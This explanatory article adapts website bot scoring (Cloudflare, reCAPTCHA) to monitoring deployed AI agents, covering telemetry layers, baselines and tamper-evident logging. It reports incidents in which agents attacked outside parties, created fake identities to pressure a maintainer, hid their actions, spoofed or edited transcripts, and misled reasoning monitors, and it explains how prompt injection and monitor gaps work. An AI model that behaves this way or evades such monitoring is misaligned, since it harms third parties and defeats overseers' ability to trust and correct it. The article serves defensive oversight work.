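# Passive behavioural scoring for monitoring deployed AI agents

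## How websites score visitors without challenging them

Passive behavioural scoring estimates how suspicious activity on a computer system is, using only records that the activity produces anyway. Websites have used it since the 2010s to distinguish human visitors from automated programs, or bots. The site, or a company working for it, records how each visitor's requests arrive, compares them with many earlier requests and gives each one a suspicion score, usually without the visitor noticing. Organisations that run AI agents have a related problem. These programs act on their behalf and do far more than anyone has time to read, and the organisations want to know when an agent misbehaves or an attacker has hijacked it. Whether the method websites use would also work for agents is an open question.

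An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through software tools. Each action is a tool call, such as running a command, reading a file or sending a web request. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for recording what software does, similarly describes an agent in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as a model that has external tools and can plan and execute tasks in a self-directed way. The trace is the ordered record of what the agent received, did and got back in one session. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, one kind of trace entry covers a single step in which a model generates a response or requests a tool call.

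On the web, passive telemetry is data that a system records as a by-product of normal activity, without testing anyone. A challenge is an explicit test that the visitor must pass, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks people to pick out the traffic lights. Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, uses "passive" more narrowly in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). It calls signals passive if a client cannot avoid sending them, such as its IP address, and "active" if the client volunteers them, such as the header in which a browser names itself. Both are passive telemetry in the wider sense, since neither involves a test.

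### From puzzles to silent scores

The earliest CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type out distorted text from an image, which people could do but programs of the time could not. By 2014 automated tools were reading such text with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023). A bot operator without such a tool could pay a CAPTCHA farm, where low-paid workers solve the puzzles by hand.

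In December 2014 Google, which runs the reCAPTCHA service, acknowledged that AI could by then read even the hardest distorted text 99.8% of the time. *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) introduced a checkbox in place of the typing. Google assessed visitors mainly through a risk analysis, built the year before, of what they did before, during and after ticking the box. Visitors whom the analysis could not classify with confidence still got a puzzle. Four years later Google removed the checkbox too. *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) announced a version that shows the visitor nothing and gives the site a score.

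Puzzles also took up a lot of human time. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA's second version, estimates that people spent 819 million hours on it over at least 512 billion sessions, or just under six seconds a session. Few visitors would complain about six seconds, but the total is large for a test that bots were learning to pass.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten families of CAPTCHA, including sliders, jigsaws and image sequences. On clean web pages, the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on average, the runner-up 73.8% and the weakest 9.4%. No agent could reliably solve every puzzle, though these were the models of early 2026 and newer ones have probably come closer. Success rates fell when Song and colleagues accepted a correct answer only if it came with a plausible record of clicks and drags. This matters for scoring because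 a visitor's behaviour while solving a puzzle provides information that the answer alone does not.

### Cloudflare's bot score

Cloudflare's scoring system is a good one to examine because the company has described it publicly at some length. Elmore and Wolters report in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare handles over a trillion requests a day, across more than a fifth of the web.

A bot score estimates how likely a web request is to come from a human rather than a program. The scale in Cloudflare's *Bot scores* runs from 1 to 99, and the direction catches people out, because a *low* bot score means a bot. (A risk score, the corresponding number for an AI agent, runs the other way: higher means more suspicious.)

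| Score | Cloudflare's label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not computed | The system did not evaluate the request |
| 1 | Automated | Near-certain bot |
| 2–29 | Likely automated | Probable bot |
| 30–99 | Likely human | Probable person |

Search-engine crawlers and other harmless bots that Cloudflare has checked have a separate "verified bot" mark, so a site can let them in despite their low scores.

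Cloudflare gives a 0 to requests that never reach its scoring system, for instance because another feature redirected them first. It warns that a 0 does not mean the request is safe or human. Nor does it mean the request is a bot, although 0 is next to the worst score on the scale. A day's average score is meaningless unless the zeros are removed first. Any monitor needs a distinct value for "not checked", and it should probably be one that nobody can mistake for a score.

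Cloudflare (2020), written when the system was new, gives the engineering reasons for combining everything into one score. The system had to score every request, at more than ten million a second, and add no more than 100 microseconds to each. It used over 250 attributes of a request. Customers could not be expected to write rules about that many attributes, but they could write a rule about one score and choose the cut-off according to how much they minded turning away real people. A single score also let Cloudflare change its detection methods without customers having to rewrite their rules.

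**Heuristics.** The simplest of those methods is the heuristics engine, which compares every request with a database of fingerprints, or combinations of technical details that Cloudflare has already tied to malicious automation. A confident match gives a score of 1. Occasionally the engine gives a 29 instead, when Cloudflare has identified automated traffic but is still working out how far the pattern overlaps with other traffic. Because 29 is the highest score in the "likely automated" band, a site that acts on everything below 30 will catch the request, while a site that acts only on near-certain bots will let it pass. In 2020 the engine had hundreds of rules that together ran in under 20 microseconds, and by Cloudflare's count they classified about 15% of all traffic on its network as bots.

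Most Cloudflare scores from 2 to 99 come from a supervised machine learning model, which engineers fit to examples with known answers. The model uses the request's headers, session characteristics and browser signals to predict the probability that the client is human. Cloudflare then maps that probability onto the 1–99 scale. It does not specify the mapping, so a score of 30 does not necessarily mean a 30% chance that the client is human.

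The 2020 version used gradient-boosted decision trees, a technique that builds many small trees of yes-or-no questions one after another, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. One such model took less than 50 microseconds to run. The training labels came partly from the heuristics engine, whose matches were reliable enough for Cloudflare to use as examples of bots. The model could then generalise to bots that no rule quite matched. This approach is sensible because nobody could label billions of requests by hand. Its weakness is that the model learns what bots look like from bots already caught.

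Operators also have to update the model as traffic changes. Cloudflare's *Machine Learning models* lists nine fixed versions between early 2019 and mid-2025, with a two-year gap between the sixth and the seventh. According to the release notes, one version corrected inaccurate scores for Firefox users and another greatly improved the scoring of Android apps, so the earlier errors affected users of particular software.

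Cloudflare replaced the fixed versions with a model that it retrains continuously on live traffic. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026) dates the change to August 31, 2026. Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* explains that each new version first runs in shadow mode, scoring real requests without affecting any visitor, while Cloudflare compares it with the current version. Among other things, the company watches how often challenged visitors solve their challenges. It does not release a new version that would score real people worse.

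When Cloudflare retrains its model, scores can shift while a site owner's rule keeps the same threshold, such as "below 30". Cloudflare tells customers about this and advises them to review their rules from time to time. Customers can keep scores stable only by refusing updates and staying on a fixed version of the model, which Cloudflare no longer maintains and which may become less accurate as traffic changes.

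Supervised models need labels, but Cloudflare's optional Anomaly Detection engine does not. It records a baseline of a site's normal traffic and flags requests that fall outside it, however the visitor's software identifies itself. Because this learning is unsupervised, it can detect a bot unlike any seen before, but it can also flag unusual requests that aren't malicious. Cloudflare advises against the engine for sites that expect large amounts of API traffic (requests that programs send to other programs), because it immediately gives automated requests a score of 1. Legitimate customers of such sites also send automated requests. This is a concern for anyone hoping to apply the method to AI agents, whose traffic is almost entirely automated.

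Cloudflare's *Bot management* notes that the company is retiring this engine and has closed it to new customers, but Cloudflare is keeping the idea behind it. *Building unique, per-customer defenses against advanced bot threats in the AI era* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes a replacement that keeps a separate, constantly updated model of normal behaviour for each customer. On a shop's site, most people browse, open a few products and perhaps fill a basket. A visitor who opens every product page in alphabetical order at a steady pace and never uses the basket stands out, even though each request looks normal on its own. In a test with early customers, 34% of the requests that the new scraping detections flagged would have passed the existing bot score. That is a substantial addition if the flags were right, but the figure comes from the vendor, which gives no false-positive rate (the share of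 harmless traffic that the system flags) with it.

**The JavaScript check.** The methods above use only what arrives at the server. To examine the browser itself, Cloudflare inserts a small invisible script into the web pages it passes on, and the visitor's browser runs it. The script looks for signs of a headless browser, which a program controls without a visible window. According to Cloudflare's *JavaScript Detections*, Cloudflare stores the result for 15 minutes in a cookie, a small file in the browser, and sends the script again before the result expires.

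The check's script is sent only with HTML pages, so it provides no data on API or mobile-app traffic, or on a visitor's first request, which arrives before any page has been sent. Ad blockers and bad connections can also make a real person fail the check. Cloudflare reasonably calls it "a type of challenge", because the browser has to perform a task it would not otherwise perform, even though the person does nothing. This makes it the least passive part of the system.

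Its successor, Precursor, runs for the whole visit. The rollout began on July 13, 2026, judging by the date on Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Elmore and Wolters describe a script that records pointer movements, typing rhythm (but not which keys) and whether the page is in view. Separate evaluators then cross-check these signals. For example, keystrokes should occur only while a text field is selected. According to Cloudflare's *Precursor*, a site can begin in a Monitor mode, in which the signals don't affect the bot score, and later switch to an Armed mode, in which they can.

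Cloudflare sets a cookie called `__cf_bm` so that an occasional odd-looking request from a real person doesn't ruin their score. Each site has a separate cookie, which holds encrypted data related to the score and expires after 30 minutes of inactivity. The system uses the cookie to measure a visitor's pattern of requests and feeds that measurement into the model, which smooths the scores over the visit. Each request still gets its own score, but that score increasingly reflects the rest of the session.

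### reCAPTCHA v3

Google discloses less about how its system works and leaves more to the site owner. *reCAPTCHA v3* scores interactions from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a good interaction). The site owner adds a script to the pages and names the actions that matter, such as "login" or "purchase". When a visitor performs one, the browser obtains a token, the site's server sends the token to Google, and Google returns the score and the action's name.

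Action names let Google analyse each kind of abuse in its own context, since abuse of a login page looks different from abuse of a comment box. Website owners can also use the names to detect forgery. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* tells owners to confirm that the name matches the one they expected, because a mismatch indicates that an attacker is trying to falsify actions.

Google suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold, the score below which a site treats a visit as suspicious. It also recommends first running the system without acting on the scores, then choosing a threshold after looking at real traffic, since scores from the first seven days may differ from long-run ones. The system has eleven score levels, but projects without a billing account receive only four of them: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. For those projects, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 flag the same visits.

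The site owner also decides how to respond to a score. Google Cloud suggests asking for a second proof of identity when a login scores low, and sending risky comments on a social site to a moderator. It advises owners to take such steps in the background instead of blocking traffic. Liu proposed combining the score with data Google cannot see, such as a customer's transaction history, or feeding it into the site's own model. Google made reCAPTCHA part of a wider product in April 2026, but Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, told existing customers that their keys and integrations would not change.

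### One request, from arrival to rule

Suppose a script tries to open an account at an online shop that uses Cloudflare. The request goes first to the nearest Cloudflare data centre, where the heuristics engine compares it with the fingerprint database and finds no match. The supervised model uses the headers, the connection details and any record of earlier requests in the session cookie to produce a score of, say, 12. Cloudflare sends any JavaScript check result with the score, as a separate yes or no.

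The shop's own rules run only after that. Cloudflare publishes a sample rule for this situation. It applies to requests that submit data to the account-creation address, exempts verified bots, and matches when either the score is below 30 or the browser has not passed the JavaScript check, so a score of 12 is enough. The recommended action is a managed challenge, in which Cloudflare adjusts how much of a test the visitor gets. If the visitor is a script that cannot pass, the sign-up ends there. Cloudflare recommends a challenge rather than a block because a person the model has misjudged loses only a few seconds and can carry on.

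The shop's logs then record the score and the engine that produced it. Customers can report wrong scores to Cloudflare, whether a person was scored as a bot or a bot as a person. Sites that score visitors silently still use challenges, but most visitors never see one.

### The four parts

Any system of this kind has four parts: telemetry, a score computed from it, a threshold, and a response to visitors whose scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Cloudflare and Google supply the telemetry and the score. The site owner sets the threshold and chooses the response, because only the owner knows how much a fake account or a lost customer costs the business.

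An organisation that monitors its own AI agents has to settle all four. It can use the trace as telemetry, but it needs to replace the question behind the score. Whether a visitor is a human or a bot is no use for monitoring a fleet of agents, because all of them are programs and even the well-behaved ones belong at the bottom of Cloudflare's scale. The question is becoming less useful on the web too. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report sessions that pass from a person to an AI agent and back again, as when a shopper browses and then leaves the checkout to an assistant, and they argue for judging behaviour instead.

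## Deciding what to detect and what to record

The operator of an AI agent needs to know whether the agent is acting within its authority, meaning the task it received, the systems it may touch and the means it may use. An agent is misbehaving if it exceeds that authority without an outside attacker causing it, and compromised if an attacker steers it through planted instructions, stolen credentials or altered software.

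This question is harder than Cloudflare's because signs of a headless browser point to a bot on any website, while the same tool call can be correct in one agent session and harmful in the next. An agent that deletes 10,000 customer records may be clearing out old data, as its user asked. A monitor can tell whether the deletion is legitimate only if someone has written down what the task allows.

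### How agents differ from web bots

The conditions that made scoring work on the web carry over to agents only in part.

The biggest gap is the shortage of labelled examples. Cloudflare could train its model on the many bots that its rules had caught, but serious agent incidents are far rarer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts in 2026 after learning that some of its models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A first filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. Four incidents are too few to train a classifier, but harmless sessions are plentiful, which favours methods that learn what normal activity looks like.

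Cloudflare can also spot a bot on one site and recognise it on the next. A company that runs agents usually sees only its own, and it would be reluctant to pool its traces because they contain private work. The model's developer may see more, since many customers use the same model, but it does not know what each customer authorised. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which organisations would exchange signed baselines of their agents' normal activity and compare each agent with a peer group that has the same purpose. It is not yet clear whether a baseline from one company's agents would suit another's.

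An agent's operator can observe much more than a website can. A site can record a visitor's requests and perhaps some mouse movements, while an operator can keep the instructions the agent received, every tool call with its result, and sometimes the agent's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the word "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) for how well people can work out from such evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended.

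That advantage shrinks if the agent can change the evidence. A web bot can forge what it sends, including its browser name and mouse movements, but it cannot normally edit Cloudflare's logs. An agent with a command line may be working on the machine that stores its trace. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models and investigates incidents, on OpenAI's July 2026 incident. METR found that the agents researched ways to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale spoofing.

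### Five targets

Five problems are worth separating, because they leave different traces and call for different records.

In hijacking by planted instructions, or prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code repository, and the agent treats them as part of its job. The trace then shows the planted text in the result of a tool call, followed by a change in the agent's behaviour, such as opening a file the task did not require or contacting a host for the first time. This order of events is the best clue. A monitor that records only actions will register the odd request but not its cause. If it records only text, it has to pick out a hostile instruction from the thousands of harmless ones in ordinary documents.

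If someone copies the key that identifies an agent and uses it elsewhere, every request carries valid identification, so checking signatures does not help. The signs of theft are in how the key and account are used. The key may be in use in two places at once, and Sharif includes detecting this among the checks that every AEBA system must support. Payments may go to new recipients, or an agent that works office hours may become busy at three in the morning. The agent itself may do nothing wrong, so its own trace can look normal throughout, and it is suspicious if the account is busy while the trace looks normal.

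Overreach in pursuit of the task is the hardest of the five to define. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with seven models. The agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. UK AISI had given them access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and had disabled the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about one in five.

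In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

No agent broke out of its test environment. The operator had deliberately given the agents internet access, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. A system that checked only whether an agent had permission to go online would have allowed all of these actions. They were unauthorised because no sensible reading of the exercise included attacking strangers, and a permission system cannot enforce a sensible reading.

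The same thing happens in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity tasks, each with a stated target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody other than that target. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account, rather than the attack being harmful or out of scope. A monitor should therefore record failed and refused actions as well as successful ones.

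Asking an agent whether its plan is acceptable is a challenge in the same sense as a CAPTCHA, and Järviniemi and colleagues have evidence that it works badly. They replayed the GitHub attack in simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They edited the summary of earlier work from which the model continued, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models tested also often attacked while answering that the attack would do harm. These simulations covered one kind of task, so the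 rates may not apply elsewhere, but they are a strong argument for recording what agents do rather than asking them about it.

These cases also show why operators need to write the scope down. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions did not specify which systems the agent could attack, but they did state that it had no internet access. A very simple rule could therefore have raised an alert on any contact with an outside host. UK AISI's set-up had no such statement. The first entry in a trace should record the task, the permitted systems and anything explicitly forbidden, so that every later entry can be compared with it.

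In a runaway loop, an agent repeats an action that keeps failing, or starts more and more sub-agents to share the work, and runs up costs until someone notices. This can happen without an attacker or an ambitious agent. The trace contains near-identical calls and rising spending with no progress. A long run is weak evidence of a loop, because agents now get very long tasks. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 discovered that its target was no longer reachable and tried to abort. When it couldn't, it broke into third parties' systems instead, and it tried to abort seven more times later in the run. Attempts to abort are unambiguous and easy to record, and someone should review a run that contains eight of them.

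Deliberate concealment usually accompanies one of the other problems, most often overreach. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of them, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

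The 44 incidents are not a random sample, so 25 out of 44 should not be read as the rate of concealment in ordinary use. METR chose 18 of the incidents from its own tests, as the most interesting among more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. Companies may have missed or withheld worse cases. The finding that no agent erased evidence may not last, given the spoofed transcripts at OpenAI.

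Concealment appears in telemetry as a disagreement between two records. For example, an agent reports that all the tests passed, but the machine's log contains no test run. Detecting concealment therefore requires at least two records of the same events, one of which the agent cannot alter.

### Six layers of telemetry

**Identity and network logs** take little extra work to collect. Most organisations already record which account logged in, from where, and which hosts each machine contacted, and their security teams can do the same for agents without changing the agent software. UK AISI discovered its incident at this layer, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had reached GitHub directly, its traffic would have looked much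 like any programmer's, so the detection was partly luck. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring evaluations while they run.

A list of permitted hosts is sometimes enough to detect misbehaviour. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) recounts two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent that already had the correct data uploaded it to a public text-sharing site just to get a web address it could cite. In the other, several agents building a spreadsheet had instructions to use only local files, but a fault kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. Both uploads went to sites the agents had no legitimate reason to use, and network logs would show that without anyone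 reading the content.

**Tool-call metadata** covers which tool the agent called, when, for how long and with what outcome. The harness, the software that passes calls between the model and its tools, can record it using very little storage. It is the natural source for finding loops, and it supplies the counts that Sharif puts in a minimal baseline, such as events per minute, the variety of tools and the cost per task. However, it doesn't include what the call contained or what the tool did while running. "Send email, succeeded" could describe a reply to a customer or a leak of the customer database, and when an agent runs a helper script, the log includes the command but not the files the script opens.

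**Operating-system events** fill that last gap. AgentSpy, a system from Bühler and colleagues, runs an agent inside a small virtual machine and records the network traffic and the system calls of every process the agent starts. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. If a script reads the private keys in a user's `~/.ssh` folder and uploads them, AgentSpy records both steps, whether the agent or an attacker planned them.

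Bühler and colleagues check these records separately for prohibitions and obligations, a distinction that is useful for any monitor. A prohibition, such as "never read a private key", is set before the run starts, and a single system call is enough to show a breach, so AgentSpy can raise an alert at once. The agent may still fulfil an obligation, such as "follow the developers' guidance", until the run ends, so AgentSpy scores obligations afterwards and a developer has to interpret the score.

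They tested the prohibitions against five categories of attack delivered through malicious skills (skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them). The rules caught four of the five and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. That is promising, but even if the true false-positive rate were almost 6%, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no false alarms in so few runs.

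The other analysis used 77 tasks, each of which an agent attempted three times. Bühler and colleagues looked at the tasks where all three attempts passed the tests on the final result. The tests did not reveal that the agent had also done things unrelated to the task in 18% of these cases and had read the files used for grading in 7%.

AgentSpy did not measurably slow the agents down, so its main drawback is that only someone who controls the machine can record system calls. When the agent hands work to an outside service, the record shows only a connection. System calls also don't show whether the agent had the authority to act, because opening the customer file produces the same call whether or not the task requires it.

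For that comparison, a reviewer needs **full prompts and outputs**, including the task itself, any planted instructions and whatever the agent wrote to other people. The operator can keep them, and usually the company that serves the model can too. Reading them takes the most effort. UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs after its incident, and the news site The Record puts the total at more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 a run. The institute used automated scanning as well as experts, since nobody routinely reads that much by hand. Full text also brings personal data into the monitor, and text planted by an attacker can mislead a language model reviewing the trace just as it misled the agent.

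Many models write **reasoning text** before they act, and reading it for signs of misbehaviour is called chain-of-thought monitoring. This is useful because an agent may state an intention before acting on it, and no other log contains that. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends it alongside other safety methods but warns that it misses some misbehaviour. Taylor, a UK AISI researcher giving a personal view, thinks overseers can usually catch deliberate misbehaviour today, for instance from an agent's reasoning or because it admits to what it did, but that this may be unusually easy with today's models.

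The 2026 incidents support both halves of that view. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of the simulated runs in which a model went through with the GitHub attack, depending on the model. A monitor that searched the reasoning for qualms or bad intentions would have found nothing in many of the other runs.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often concluded that the GitHub maintainer was simulated, citing evidence such as a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project, though many human programmers keep such files too. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran a reasoning-based monitor over that transcript, it missed the attack because it accepted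 the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The same monitor caught the other incidents. Anthropic's newer monitors for sandbox escapes, which can block an agent while it works, reliably caught the behaviour.

Some providers return a model's reasoning only in encrypted form, and reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models could work out more without writing, and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, could increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,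 report from UK AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Operators should use reasoning text when they can get it, but their monitors should also work without it.

**Internal activations** are the numbers that a model computes on the way to each word. Only someone who runs the model can record them, so companies that rent one over the internet cannot. Because activations take up a lot of storage, a developer would more likely score them immediately with a small classifier, called an activation probe, than store them. They are attractive for detecting concealment because an agent cannot edit them as it might edit a log file. There is little evidence from real incidents. Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos 5, which in some cases "weakly suggested" a mismatch between what the model stated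 and its internal state. Henry found no sign that anyone had read the activations of the models in OpenAI's incident, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with long, agentic tasks.

The table lists what each layer could contribute to detecting each target. Bold marks the layer most likely to contain the evidence. These are judgements based on what the layers contain, not measured detection rates.

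| Layer | Planted instructions | Stolen credentials | Overreach | Runaway loop | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and network logs | New destinations | **One key in use in two places** | Contact with unlisted hosts | High request volume | Disguised traffic |
| Tool-call metadata | Sudden change of tools | Calls from an unfamiliar machine | Tools the task does not need | **Repeated calls, rising cost** | Gaps in the sequence |
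| Operating-system events | Secret files opened | Nothing, if the thief works elsewhere | Files outside the task | Processes that keep restarting | **Edited or deleted logs** |
| Full prompts and outputs | **The planted text** | Nothing, if the thief works elsewhere | **Actions that do not fit the task** | Repeated text | False reports |
| Reasoning text | Reaction to the planted text | Nothing, if the thief works elsewhere | Plans and excuses | Signs of being stuck | Stated intention to hide |
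| Internal activations | Unproven | Nothing, if the thief works elsewhere | Unproven | Unproven | Weak early evidence |

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes today's typical arrangement as one AI agent reviewing another's actions and reasoning, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. An organisation starting from nothing would do better to begin with network logs and tool-call metadata, which are cheap to collect and can cover every session from the first day. Operating-system events are worth adding wherever agents run code, because metadata is weakest there. Full text is necessary for checking alerts, but the organisation can keep it for a shorter time and show it to fewer people.

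### Keeping the records trustworthy

All of this depends on the records being true and complete. The simplest protection is to keep them on a separate machine that the agent's account cannot access. AgentSpy partly protects its records. It records events at the operating system instead of relying on the agent's own reports, but it collects the files inside the virtual machine and copies them out only when the run ends. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine might get to them first. A monitor for real use should send each event to the separate machine as it happens.

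Sharif's AEBA draft adds a way to detect tampering with the recorded events. The software that runs the agent writes an event for each action, with the time, the type of action, its details and identifiers for the agent and the machine it runs on. Each event also has a sequence number and a hash of the previous event. A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. The software then signs the event with a secret key, so a recipient can verify who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

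If an attacker deletes event 14,823 from the log, event 14,824 still contains the hash of the missing event. The collector, the program that receives the events, therefore finds a gap in the numbering and a hash that matches no event in the log. If the attacker changes event 14,823 instead, the event no longer matches its signature or the hash in event 14,824. The draft requires collectors to reject events without a valid signature and to log them as a possible attack. It also recommends rejecting events with timestamps more than 300 seconds off, which makes it harder to present old events as new.

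The draft also requires a signed event whenever the agent's software or model changes. Without it, a routine model upgrade could look as if someone had hijacked every agent in the company at once.

A signature proves who signed an event, but not that the event is accurate. The draft allows agents to sign their own events, so a compromised agent could sign a false account of what it did. Signing is safer when the surrounding software does it, with a key that the agent cannot read. A chain of hashes also passes verification when an action was never recorded, such as a helper script opening files. And if events stop, no later event will expose the gap.

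AEBA is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif is the only author and submitted it independently. The front page gives an expiry date of 17 October 2026 and states that such documents should be cited only as work in progress. Some details are also unresolved. For example, one passage requires every event to include a nonce, a single-use number that helps to expose copied events, but the list of mandatory fields omits it. The design is worth borrowing, but a vendor's claim to "comply with AEBA" should not count for much.

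Even flawless records can miss incidents if they cover only some of the agents. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside AI companies test six claims about monitoring. The first is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents internally. Gaps in coverage can easily arise. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but its method for finding those transcripts missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission only while assembling transcripts for METR.

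To measure coverage, an operator needs a count of sessions from a source other than the monitor, such as the bills for using the model, because the monitor's own count would not reveal the sessions it missed. If the bills show 10,000 sessions in a day and the monitor has complete records of 9,400, coverage is 94% and the operator has 600 sessions to explain.

Missing telemetry should also raise an alert. The software around the agent can send a regular "still running" event even when the agent is idle, so the monitor can detect within minutes that the events have stopped. Operators can also inject synthetic events that ought to trigger an alert and check that one arrives. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes this practice as a way to catch security controls that fail silently. A session with missing records should count as unchecked, like Cloudflare's unscored requests, because an agent that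 switched off its logging could otherwise be rated low-risk.

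## Computing a score from an agent's activity

Serious incidents are too rare to train on, so many risk scores measure how far a session departs from the agent's usual behaviour. The operator therefore needs a baseline, which is a statistical description of that behaviour. It can be as simple as a table of how often one tool call follows another.

### Building a baseline

The natural baseline is the agent's own past sessions. It should exclude sessions under investigation, sessions with missing records, and test runs in which somebody deliberately provoked the agent. The remaining sessions should cover a full business cycle. If an invoicing agent's baseline contains only mid-month days, its legitimate month-end work will look suspicious.

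Operators can't read every session to confirm that the baseline is clean, but they can have a reviewer check a random sample. If the reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen sessions and finds nothing wrong, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the sessions are bad. A few missed bad sessions will barely change a table of frequencies, but bad behaviour that happens every day will become part of what the monitor treats as normal.

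The operator should also keep some clean sessions out of the baseline and use them to check the scores, because a session that helped to build the baseline will look more normal than a new one would. Repeated attempts at the same task should either all go into the baseline or all be held out. This separation is easy to get wrong. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audited monitors on four sets of test data and found that in one published set, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data.

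A separate baseline for each agent is the most sensitive option, since a €5,000 payment may be routine for a purchasing agent and alarming for a support agent. However, separate baselines take the longest to learn. A baseline for a group of similar agents has plenty of data from the start, but it can hide large differences within the group. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor wrongly flagged 2.67% of harmless cases overall but 14.29% of those in a simulated Slack workspace. Both figures are rough because they come from only two false alarms, but they show how an average can hide a much higher rate in one setting. Agents in a group should share a purpose and a set of tools, not just a department or an underlying model.

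An operator can also blend the two, using this formula for the probability of a step:

p = (c + m × g) / (n + m)

Here n is how many times the agent has been at this point in its work, c is how many of those times it took the step, and g is the step's probability in the whole group. The number m sets how much weight the group gets. With g = 0.02 and m = 50, if the agent has been at this point only 10 times and has never taken the step, the formula gives 1/60, or about 0.017, which is close to the group's 0.02. After 950 times without the step, it gives 1/1,000, because the agent's own record now has much more weight than the group's.

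For a new agent, n is zero and the formula returns the group's probability. If there is no comparable group, the operator can start with scores set by hand. *FinHarness* (2026) describes such a scheme for finance agents. Before each tool call, the system computes five signals. One ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 depending on the tool's permission level. Another is 0.85 if a parameter is on a list of dangerous ones. A third adds points for odd arguments, such as 0.40 for a large amount and 0.35 for text typical of an injection attack, up to a maximum of 0.70.

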